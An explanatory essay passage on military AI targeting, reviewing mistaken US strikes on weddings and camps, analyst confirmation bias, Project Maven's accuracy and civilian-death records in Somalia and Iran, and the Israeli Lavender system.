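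Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations but failed to win consensus. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek account of the conference, adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. In earlier rounds, the United States and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The United States also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.

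The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported negotiations. Some observers and former military officials now suggest preparing to negotiate outside the UN framework, as states did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. The resulting treaties bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia joined neither.

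Decision-support systems mostly fall outside the Geneva talks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes Robbins's software. A treaty with that scope could ban every autonomous weapon and still let an operator approve the software's suggestions after a glance. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution that addressed military AI more broadly.

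## Weddings and camps struck by mistake

US strikes have killed wedding guests several times since 2001, so the wedding in Robbins's example is plausible. US forces have also hit a supposed training camp where Bedouin families were living, and a car in Kabul whose driver they mistook for a bomber. People interpreted the images and intelligence in these cases, and nobody has publicly attributed any of the strikes to image-recognition software.

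| Place and date | Weapon | What US forces believed they were attacking | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukaradeeb, Iraq, May 2004 | Aircraft, with ground troops | A safe house for foreign fighters | About 40 to 45 |
| Deh Bala, Afghanistan, July 2008 | Aircraft | A large group of Taliban | 22 in early reports, 47 in the Afghan inquiry |
| Al-Majala, Yemen, December 2009 | Cruise missiles | An al-Qaeda training camp | 55 in the Yemeni inquiry, more in some other counts |
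| Rad'a, Yemen, December 2013 | Drone | A convoy with a wanted al-Qaeda member in it | At least 12 |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, August 2021 | Drone | A car bomb | 10 |

### Wedding parties attacked from aircraft

Soldiers may mistake celebratory gunfire at a wedding for an attack. In July 2002, US aircraft struck a wedding party at Deh Rawood in Afghanistan. US investigators counted 34 dead and the Afghan government 48, according to ADST, an association that records the history of American diplomacy. The Los Angeles Times' *40 Killed in U.S. Attack on Iraqi Border Village* (2004) reported that US officials apologised but insisted their forces had responded properly to what seemed to be hostile fire.

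Gunfire may also have prompted the attack on Mukaradeeb, a hamlet of 11 houses near Iraq's border with Syria. US ground troops and helicopters struck it at about three in the morning on 19 May 2004. Officers said that they had "very strong intelligence" about a safe house for foreign fighters, and that their troops had called in aircraft after coming under fire. Iraqis said that wedding guests had been shooting in celebration. In *U.S. denies report aircraft attacked an Iraq wedding*, a doctor says that American troops came to investigate the shots and left before the helicopters attacked, which would mean that soldiers had been close enough to recognise a wedding. He worked in Ramadi, hundreds of kilometres away, and was probably repeating what survivors had told him.

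Gilmore (2004), in *Insurgent Route Was Struck, Not Wedding Party, U.S. Maintains*, reports that Brigadier General Mark Kimmitt, a US military spokesman, defended the attack. Kimmitt said the target was about 35 men and some women beside four-wheel-drive vehicles, far from any town, and that early morning was an odd time for a wedding. Another official doubted that a wedding party would have 34 men and only six women. According to *US soldiers started to shoot us, one by one*, General James Mattis, who commanded the Marines in the area, asked how many people would go to the middle of the desert for a wedding.

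These arguments are weak. Families lived in that part of the desert, and wedding guests could have been staying overnight at three in the morning, even though the ceremony itself was unlikely to be held then. The number of women was also disputed. A police chief in Ramadi said 10 women and 15 children were among the dead, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. 'fires on wedding'*. The officers also gave these reasons after the attack, and they did not say that anyone had considered beforehand whether the gathering was a wedding.

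The troops found weapons, foreign passports, Iraqi and Syrian money and a satellite radio, which Kimmitt took to confirm the intelligence. But many people in the area lived by smuggling, and the Los Angeles Times pointed out that smugglers could have owned all of these items. *Iraq Desert Bombing Video Shows Carnage* (Faramarzi, 2004) describes film of a destroyed house with pieces of musical instruments and tufts of women's hair. The film is good evidence of a celebration, but it does not rule out the presence of fighters or smugglers. Kimmitt soon conceded "some inconsistencies" and promised an investigation. The military does not appear to have published the result, and Mackie (2016), in *Mukaradeeb Military Action*, was still requesting its records twelve years later.

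On 6 July 2008, US aircraft bombed a group of people escorting a bride to her new husband's village in Deh Bala, a district in eastern Afghanistan. The US military said it had targeted a large group of Taliban, according to The Independent's *US to investigate air strike that killed 47 Afghan civilians*, but it told the press little about what the pilots had seen. A local official suspected that the strike was linked to a militant attack on a police checkpoint the night before, according to a report republished by RAWA (2008), an Afghan women's association. If he was right, US forces may have been looking for the attackers when they came across the wedding party.

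Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) describes the party as a "target of opportunity", a military term for a target that forces had not planned to attack. Forces had therefore probably not spent days observing the party, as they would before a planned strike. The Independent reported that the aircraft hit the group twice, so the crews may have had a chance to look again between the attacks.

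Dawn's *US-led forces bomb wedding party* reported a toll of 22 on the first day. CBS News reported that an Afghan government commission later counted 47 dead civilians, 39 of them women and children, including the bride. The US military at first denied killing any civilians, then opened its own inquiry. It does not appear to have published the findings.

### The supposed training camp at al-Majala

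The strike most like Robbins's example hit al-Majala, a hamlet in southern Yemen that the attackers believed to be a training camp. At six in the morning on 17 December 2009, the US Navy fired as many as five cruise missiles at it. A cruise missile flies to coordinates chosen before launch, without a pilot or drone operator guiding it who can take a last look at the target. According to Human Rights Watch's *Between a Drone and Al-Qaeda* (2013), each missile carried 166 small bombs, and the families in the Bedouin camp were asleep.

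US forces probably had plenty of time to look at the place. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *The civilian massacre the US neither confirms nor denies* (2012) that residents had noticed a spotter plane overhead for some weeks. Nobody seems to have published the plane's images, but they would presumably have shown tents and herds.

The published intelligence was more about one man than the camp. Saleh al-Anbouri, known as al-Kazami, had fought in Afghanistan in the 1980s and later spent about two years in a Yemeni prison. US commanders believed he was planning to attack the US embassy, and the provincial governor said he had brought in as many as 20 foreign members of al-Qaeda. Residents told Human Rights Watch they had not seen a training camp but could not be sure.

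They did describe six strangers who had arrived 20 days earlier and were using dynamite to dig a well about a kilometre away. After the strike, masked men took the strangers' bodies away. Militants were therefore probably present at al-Majala, but the evidence that anyone was training there is much weaker. From above, explosions and unfamiliar men might have seemed to confirm a report of a camp, though US officials are not known to have said they saw either.

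Yemen's government said it had carried out the attack and killed 34 terrorists at a training camp. A Yemeni parliamentary inquiry found that the attack killed 14 suspected al-Qaeda members and 41 civilians, 21 of them children. Amnesty International (2010) gave the same totals and published photographs of parts of a US missile. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 47, while the Long War Journal's *Evidence presented of US involvement in 2009 airstrike in Yemen* (2010) mentions reports of 60 to 90.

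The parliamentary inquiry blamed faulty intelligence, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). It also concluded that the authorities could have reached al-Kazami by other means. Residents said he regularly passed checkpoints where security forces could have arrested him.

General David Petraeus, who commanded US forces in the region, either did not know the true toll or did not accept it. According to a leaked diplomatic cable from January 2010, he told Yemen's president that the only civilians killed were al-Kazami's wife and two children.

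### Two drone strikes

On 12 December 2013, a drone strike on a wedding procession near Rad'a in central Yemen killed at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 other people. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014) reconstructs the strike, mainly from interviews with relatives of the victims. Eleven cars and pickup trucks were carrying 50 to 60 people to the groom's village. Nearly all were men, and a Yemeni official said many had assault rifles. People in the procession could hear a drone overhead, and it grew louder when the convoy stopped to wait for a car with a flat tyre. Three or four men jumped out of a pickup truck and ran, and then four missiles struck.

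Anonymous US officials said that all the dead were militants and that the target, a wanted al-Qaeda member named Shawqi al-Badani, was wounded but escaped. Yemen's state news agency also described the target as an al-Qaeda leader's car. But two days after the strike, the provincial governor and a general called the killings a mistake. They gave the families the equivalent of about $159,000, along with 101 assault rifles, a traditional gesture of apology. The US government conducted two investigations but refused to publish the details, according to PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014).

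President Obama had announced his near-certainty standard seven months earlier. Human Rights Watch asks why US forces, if they were tracking al-Badani, could not have attacked before or after the procession. Without the drone's video, outsiders cannot tell whether the operators failed to recognise a wedding or recognised it and fired anyway.

Much more is known about the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, because the US military admitted the mistake and explained how it happened. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021) is the transcript of a briefing by the general in charge. McKenzie said that his forces had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. When a white Corolla arrived at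 a compound that US forces associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, they followed the car with drones for about eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. During the day he picked up passengers, stopped at offices, loaded the car and dropped them off one by one. This might have looked like an ordinary working day to someone who had not heard the warnings. At 4:53 p.m., while the car was parked in a courtyard, a missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians. Seven were children, and the youngest was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

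Before the Kabul strike, the strike team had seen only two adult men. When it reviewed the video, it found partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, later found evidence of children there two minutes before the launch. Said concluded that nobody had broken the law and blamed "execution errors", confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he interviewed 29 people and that his full report is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check his reasoning.

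The Intercept (2021) argues that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". In Kabul there was plenty of evidence of a threat, but very little that Ahmadi's car was part of it. White Corollas are common in the city, so the warning about one narrowed the search only slightly. McKenzie maintained that the suspicious compound was an ISIS-K site, since militants fired rockets from it the next day. Even if he was right, a visit to the compound would not show that Ahmadi was a militant.

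McKenzie called the Kabul attack "not a rushed strike", but also said that "extreme time pressure" had left no chance to learn the pattern of life. Said described it as "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that the mistake raises doubts about the program's basic methods. The threat to the airport was unusual, but a similar mistake happened at al-Majala after weeks of surveillance.

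### Seeing what one expects

In at least four of the five cases, US forces had reason to expect enemies before they interpreted what they saw. The same may be true of Deh Bala, if the official was right about the checkpoint. Much of what the forces then saw fit an innocent explanation just as well.

| What people observed | How it fitted the suspected threat | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire at Mukaradeeb | The troops were under attack | Guests were celebrating |
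| Armed men in a convoy at Rad'a | Fighters were on the move | Men in tribal areas often carry rifles, including at weddings |
| Few women in the procession at Rad'a | It was a military group | Yemeni weddings are segregated |
| A man handing over a computer bag in Kabul | The airport bomber had used such a bag | Someone was passing on a computer |
| A large fireball after the Kabul strike | The car had contained explosives | A propane tank had ignited |

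Said gave the explanation about the computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The fireball helped to hide the mistake but could not have caused it, because it came after the launch. McKenzie said the strike team took the fireball for a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car was a bomb.

A made-up example shows how little such evidence may prove. Suppose rifles are visible in 80% of militant convoys in a region and 60% of wedding convoys. Seeing rifles then multiplies the odds that a convoy is militant by 80/60, or about 1.33. An analyst who thought a convoy was equally likely to be militant or a wedding party should now be 57% sure that it is militant. One who was already 90% sure should now be 92% sure. Almost all of the second analyst's confidence comes from what they believed before seeing the rifles.

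Local people could have corrected some of these beliefs. The families at al-Majala knew who lived in the tents, and hundreds of people in Rad'a and its villages could probably have confirmed that there was a wedding. In Kabul, McKenzie's forces learned only afterwards that one of the buildings Ahmadi visited contained an aid organisation's office. A telephone call or a search of public records might have been enough to find out who used the building.

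There are real objections to asking who uses a building: the question may warn the target, an informant may lie, and US forces had nobody on the ground in Kabul outside the airport. But an agency can ask without mentioning a planned strike, and even an unreliable informant may suggest an explanation the analysts have not considered.

*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines four US and Israeli operations, including the one in Kabul, in which military investigators found that people had misinterpreted aerial images. In Gaza in 2014, for example, drone operators identified several figures as Hamas members, and Israeli forces killed four of them, all children. Krebs chose cases in which the armed forces had released their findings, so her study cannot show how often such mistakes happen. She proposes telling commanders when analysts disagree about an image and making evidence from other sources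 more prominent. She does not think commanders would do better without aerial video.

### Militants among the guests

The US account of the Rad'a strike may be partly true. Three Yemeni officials told Human Rights Watch that al-Qaeda members had joined the procession, possibly for camouflage. Some witnesses told Iona Craig, a journalist who visited the site, that another wanted man, Nasr al-Hotami, had been in the pickup truck that the first missile hit. Other witnesses said they knew neither him nor al-Badani. Human Rights Watch concluded that the convoy was a wedding procession and may have included al-Qaeda members.

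Abd al-Salam Muhammad, a Yemeni security analyst, believed that all 12 dead men were civilians because officials had apologised with money and guns, al-Qaeda had not called any of the men martyrs, and their families had displayed the bodies in public. These are reasonable grounds, though al-Qaeda does not always name its dead. Militants could still have been in the convoy, because the men who ran from the truck may have escaped.

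The description "merely a wedding" is therefore too simple, because an operator could correctly recognise a wedding but wrongly conclude that no wanted man was there. Even if a commander correctly believed that he was there, an attack could still be unlawful, because the other guests remain civilians whose likely deaths count against the strike.

The same problem arises in smaller gatherings. In August 2012, a US drone killed five men outside a mosque in Khashamir, a village in Yemen. Three were suspected members of al-Qaeda. The others were Salim bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had just preached against al-Qaeda, and a relative, a policeman who had come to protect him. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* points out that data about who meets whom cannot show whether those people are planning an attack or arguing about ideology.

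This also complicates counting false alarms. If nobody was training at al-Majala, an alert calling it a training camp would have been false, even with 14 militants there. But an agency that counts an alert as correct whenever a militant dies at the site would record it as a success. Its figures would then overstate how well the software finds camps and leave out the 41 civilians.

### What a wrong strike costs afterwards

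The harm to survivors can continue for years. Unexploded bombs at al-Majala killed at least four more people, including a father whose young son had brought one home in 2012. Human Rights Watch met three children who had survived the attack and were still having nightmares more than three years later. Two were orphans, and relatives were paying for their medical treatment. At Rad'a, a sheikh who had lost his son said people could no longer sleep because they feared another strike.

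Most families at al-Majala refused an offer of about $25,000 for each death, partly because the authorities would not promise to hold anyone responsible. After the strike in Khashamir, a Yemeni security official gave the cleric's relatives $100,000 in cash and said it came from the United States, but his agency refused to confirm this in writing.

Wrong strikes can also turn people against the forces that need their help. The groom at Deh Bala, who was about 15, told NBC (2008) that he had thought American forces were there to protect Afghans and that he would never forgive them. Four days after the strike on al-Majala, an al-Qaeda member addressed a protest there and told Yemeni soldiers that his group's quarrel was with America, not with them. The strike in Khashamir killed a man who had been arguing against al-Qaeda in his own community. These cases show anger and an attempt to exploit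 it, but they do not establish how many people joined al-Qaeda as a result.

The loss of cooperation also makes later alerts harder to check. An analyst who wants to know whether a gathering is a wedding may need help from a village elder or the local police, who are less likely to give it if an earlier strike killed their relatives. The rule for choosing an alert threshold should include this loss in the harm of a false alarm that leads to a strike. If it doubled the harm of a strike that was already 99 times as bad as leaving a real camp alone, the required probability that the site is a camp would rise from 99% to about 99.5%.

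Mistaken strikes also damage trust in official statements. The US military at first denied killing civilians at Deh Bala, and its leaders defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks. People who remember those statements have reason to doubt the next denial, even if it is true. Within an agency, operators who know about a mistake may become too skeptical of the next alert and dismiss a real camp. If the agency conceals the mistake, they may keep trusting the source that misled them.

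### Human errors as training data

Requiring a person's approval for a strike does not guarantee that the decision is right. In these strikes, people interpreted the evidence and decided to attack. In Kabul, the commander of the strike cell had the authority to fire, and the commander's team had watched the car for eight hours, but the missile still killed ten civilians.

These cases do not show whether software would do better or worse than human analysts. They cannot provide a human error rate, because they are known only because something went wrong, while a strike that an analyst stopped after recognising a wedding would rarely make the news. Software that detects people might have drawn attention to the partly hidden figures in the Kabul courtyard, but it would not necessarily have corrected the belief that the car was a bomb.

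Software trained on analysts' judgements could also learn their mistakes. Suppose an agency's analysts labelled 100 places in its images as training camps, but 10 were really herders' camps and nobody found out. A network trained on these examples may learn to treat herders' tents as signs of a training camp. Testing it against labels from the same analysts would hide the problem. A network that repeated every label would score 100% on these images, while one that correctly rejected only the 10 herders' camps would score 90%.

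To find such errors, someone has to check independently what was at each site, for example by visiting it or talking to people who lived there. In Kabul, an investigation led the military to correct its judgement within three weeks. An agency that had added the images to its training data on the day of the strike would have labelled Ahmadi's car as a bomb.

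## What happened when militaries added image-recognition software

The closest real counterpart to Robbins's system is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that began in 2017. Its software searches drone video and satellite images for vehicles, people and buildings, and humans review what it finds. The software now also helps them choose a weapon and order a strike. US forces have used it in Somalia, Iraq, Syria and Iran, so there is some evidence of how such software works in practice, although most of the records are secret.

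### From drone video to strike orders

Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team to use AI to analyse the video and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Its first product reached the Middle East that December. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes how it recognised objects in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone.

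Google was an early contractor on Project Maven. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the project, Newsmax reports, and the company let the contract expire. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. The early software only detected objects, as Robbins's does, and officials at the time presented Maven as an intelligence tool, separate from the choice of targets. The journalist Katrina Manson disputes this in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, the project's founders intended from the start to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

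The detections now feed the Maven Smart System, which shows information from many sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Possible targets appear in yellow boxes. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from early 2024, adds that blue outlines mark schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models also let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English. Anthropic supplied the first of these models, before a dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on their use.

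The Maven Smart System is still a decision-support system, because a person has to order the strike. But Robbins's software stops at the alert, while Maven also makes suggestions at the later steps. An operator who accepts a false alarm can go straight to a ranked list of ways to attack the supposed target. Previously, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, staff had to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. That was slow and may have introduced copying errors, but each transfer also gave someone a chance to ask whether the target was real.

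In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that the system would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, based partly on figures from Palantir.

### How often the software was right

Few accuracy figures for Maven are public, and all of them came through journalists. Trajectory Magazine repeats a report that the first version was about 80% accurate after a week in use. Manson gives much lower figures for the first generation of models in unfamiliar terrain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation that draws on her book. The only comparison with human analysts comes from a Bloomberg report relayed in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

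| Time | Task and conditions | Software | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 or soon after | Identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video | About 80% | No figure |
| First generation of models | Detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | No figure |
| Reported in early 2024 | Identifying objects in tests | About 60% | 84% |

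These numbers do not form a trend, because the conditions differed. The training images came mostly from deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere. In Ukraine it performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that did most to develop the Maven Smart System, also noticed that it performed worse when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it. A camp detector trained on images from one region could likewise perform worse in another.

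Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still find more targets. Suppose 1,000 images contain 100 rocket launchers, spread evenly, and analysts have time to examine only 100 images. They will see 10 launchers and, if they recognise 84% of them, find about eight. Software that searches every image and finds 60% of the launchers will flag 60. If analysts then check those and recognise 84%, they will find about 50. There are too few analysts to examine every image. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

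The published figures do not include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of Maven's alerts. A 60% success rate is consistent with five false alarms for every real launcher or with five hundred. The figures also omit how many false alarms analysts accept as real, which matters most to civilians who could be hit by mistake, such as guests at a wedding.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, runs the image-recognition part of Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's successes that the agency is improving the models to "meet or exceed" human performance at detection, classification and tracking, but gives no figure. Improvement towards human accuracy would be consistent with the 2024 figures, but it would not show that the models have reached human accuracy.

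The NGA also sends out some reports that no person has worked on. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that these are labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the report. Whitworth wants commanders and the president to know this so they can ask further questions. The label could also stop a commander from treating an alert and a later report as independent evidence when both came from the same software. Whitworth said a human may need to double-check the model when it is used for targeting, but the label doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

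### Detections that led to strikes

One detection with a known consequence came in October 2019, during the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts the episode using Manson's book and NPR interviews. While most US surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

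A farm labourer called Barakat told NPR that he was on his way home from an olive press when helicopters hit the vehicle he was in. He lost his right arm, and the two friends travelling with him died. The US military rejected his claim to be a civilian victim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. The detection would have counted as a success in a test that measured only whether Maven could detect vehicles.

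In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. This was apparently the first time a US official had publicly connected Maven with particular strikes. Airwars found that one of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian death. When reporters asked about the software, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If that is accurate, the command either had not kept a record of where its targets came from or could not find it. Without that record, it cannot learn whether the software's alert was wrong or a person misjudged a correct one.

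Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that Moore also said her command had had "more opportunities to target" in the previous two or three months. Fighting in the region had increased over those months, so the software may not have been the main reason. But if detection software does create more opportunities, it could increase civilian deaths even if each strike is as careful as before.

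### Civilian deaths in Somalia

On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation by Namir Shabibi into what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived. Manson had reported that US special forces received the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its models were first trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, Shabibi compared all the alleged US strikes that Airwars had recorded for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

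| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

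The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The average number of deaths per strike is even more uncertain, because one strike on a crowded place can change it considerably.

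The rules for strikes also loosened in the same years. On 30 March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", according to The War Horse. Strikes there no longer required near certainty that civilians would be safe, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command at the time, said that the looser rules allowed faster attacks, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The same article quotes an insider who had worked in Afghanistan, where a strike normally had to pass five checks. He said the requirements were lower in Africa.

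The surge in strikes began before Maven could have caused it. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in 2012 to 2016 combined, and Maven reached Somalia only at the end of those nine months. The new rules better explain the start of the surge. Because they also applied during roughly the last eight months of the period "before Maven", a fairer test would compare only those eight months with the months after December 2017. However, they contain so few strikes that the result would be very uncertain.

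Estimates of civilian deaths vary by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the US campaign since 2007 has killed between 91 and 167 civilians, based on local reports that Airwars judged fair or US forces confirmed. US forces have confirmed five deaths. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under the relaxed standards the military might count more dead civilians as combatants. That would lower the official count more than Airwars', but the Airwars count has a different weakness. If local journalists paid more attention as strikes became more frequent, Airwars would have recorded a larger share of the deaths.

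Shabibi acknowledges most of this in the investigation. She names the looser rules as another cause and says it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events but suggests that AI caused the rise. The text makes the narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support this, since deaths per strike did not fall, but Maven might still have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more.

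The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to avoiding wars and protecting civilians when wars happen, and helped the US military fight responsibly and precisely. Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures on civilian deaths.

Individual cases could reveal more than the totals. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry into a strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child in 2018, after Maven had arrived. Such inquiries could state whether software had flagged the vehicle or building and what the operator did to check it. With a few dozen such answers, outsiders could compare strikes that began with an alert to other strikes carried out under the same rules.

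### The campaign in Iran

US forces used Maven on a much larger scale when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. According to a CSIS count reported by Newsmax, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Little can be inferred from these numbers about how long people considered each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but analysts may have prepared many of them months earlier, and several teams can work at once. The later pace is more informative, because an attacker uses up its prepared list and has to find new targets. It is unclear how much of the tenfold increase is due to software, since the number of strikes also depends on how many ships, aircraft and missiles are within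 range.

A faster campaign makes more mistakes unless its error rate falls in proportion. Suppose 1% of the places on a target list are not military. On average, an army that strikes 50 places a day will hit a wrong one every two days, and one that strikes 400 will hit four every day. Investigators would also have eight times as many wrong strikes to examine, and their first findings might come too late to correct the next day's list.

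### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. Newsmax reports an Iranian statement that all 168 were children.

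The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International examined satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An outdated record that still treated the building as part of the base could plausibly explain the strike, but the building's history does not establish this. Planners might also have chosen the wrong building from a correct record.

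The software's role is less clear. US forces were using Maven in the campaign, but this does not show that it identified the school as a target. It could have flagged the building in an image, displayed a target that people had put on a list years before, or had nothing to do with the strike. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war. Responsibility for an error would differ in each case, and so would the remedy. For example, better image recognition would not correct an old list unless somebody used it to check the entries.

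Minab also shows that the blue outlines on Maven's map protect a school only if someone has entered it as a school. From above, a former military building may look much as it did before, but the wall, which had been there for about ten years, was the visible sign that the building's use might have changed. A reviewer who compared old and new images of the site, as a careful operator would with a suspected camp, could have noticed the wall and asked who was using the building.

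On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that a person supervising several systems may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike.

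Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would ask whether the system relies on statistics, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators can audit its decisions. All these questions apply to Maven, even though it keeps a human in the loop at each strike.

### Lavender

The most serious allegations about hasty review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that ranked people rather than places. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

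According to these officers, a review of several hundred marked people had found that about 10% had only a loose connection with an armed group, or none. At that rate, the whole list would contain about 3,700 people marked in error. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch an error if the voice on a suspect's phone was a woman's, but it would miss nearly every man the software had wrongly marked.

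An error rate of 10% among marked people means a precision of 90%, far above the 0.45% of the camp software in the worked example. Reviewers may easily stop looking for errors when the list contains so few. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would teach the software to find people like them. Yee describes the same problem with the word "terrorist".

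The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack is lawful. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the military has been able to test either account. Both accounts describe a computer tool that combines intelligence about people and a human who approves the target. They disagree about whether the tool marked the people and whether the human examined the evidence.

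Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar of international relations, classifies Lavender and Maven as decision-support systems because people make the final decisions. This classification is correct, but the term "decision-support system", like "human in the loop", sets no minimum standard for human review.

Another Israeli system, the Gospel, is closer to Robbins's example because it recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The published error rate is for Lavender, which uses data such as telephone contacts, and does not apply to the Gospel or to a search for camps in satellite images.

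### The evidence for saving time and lives

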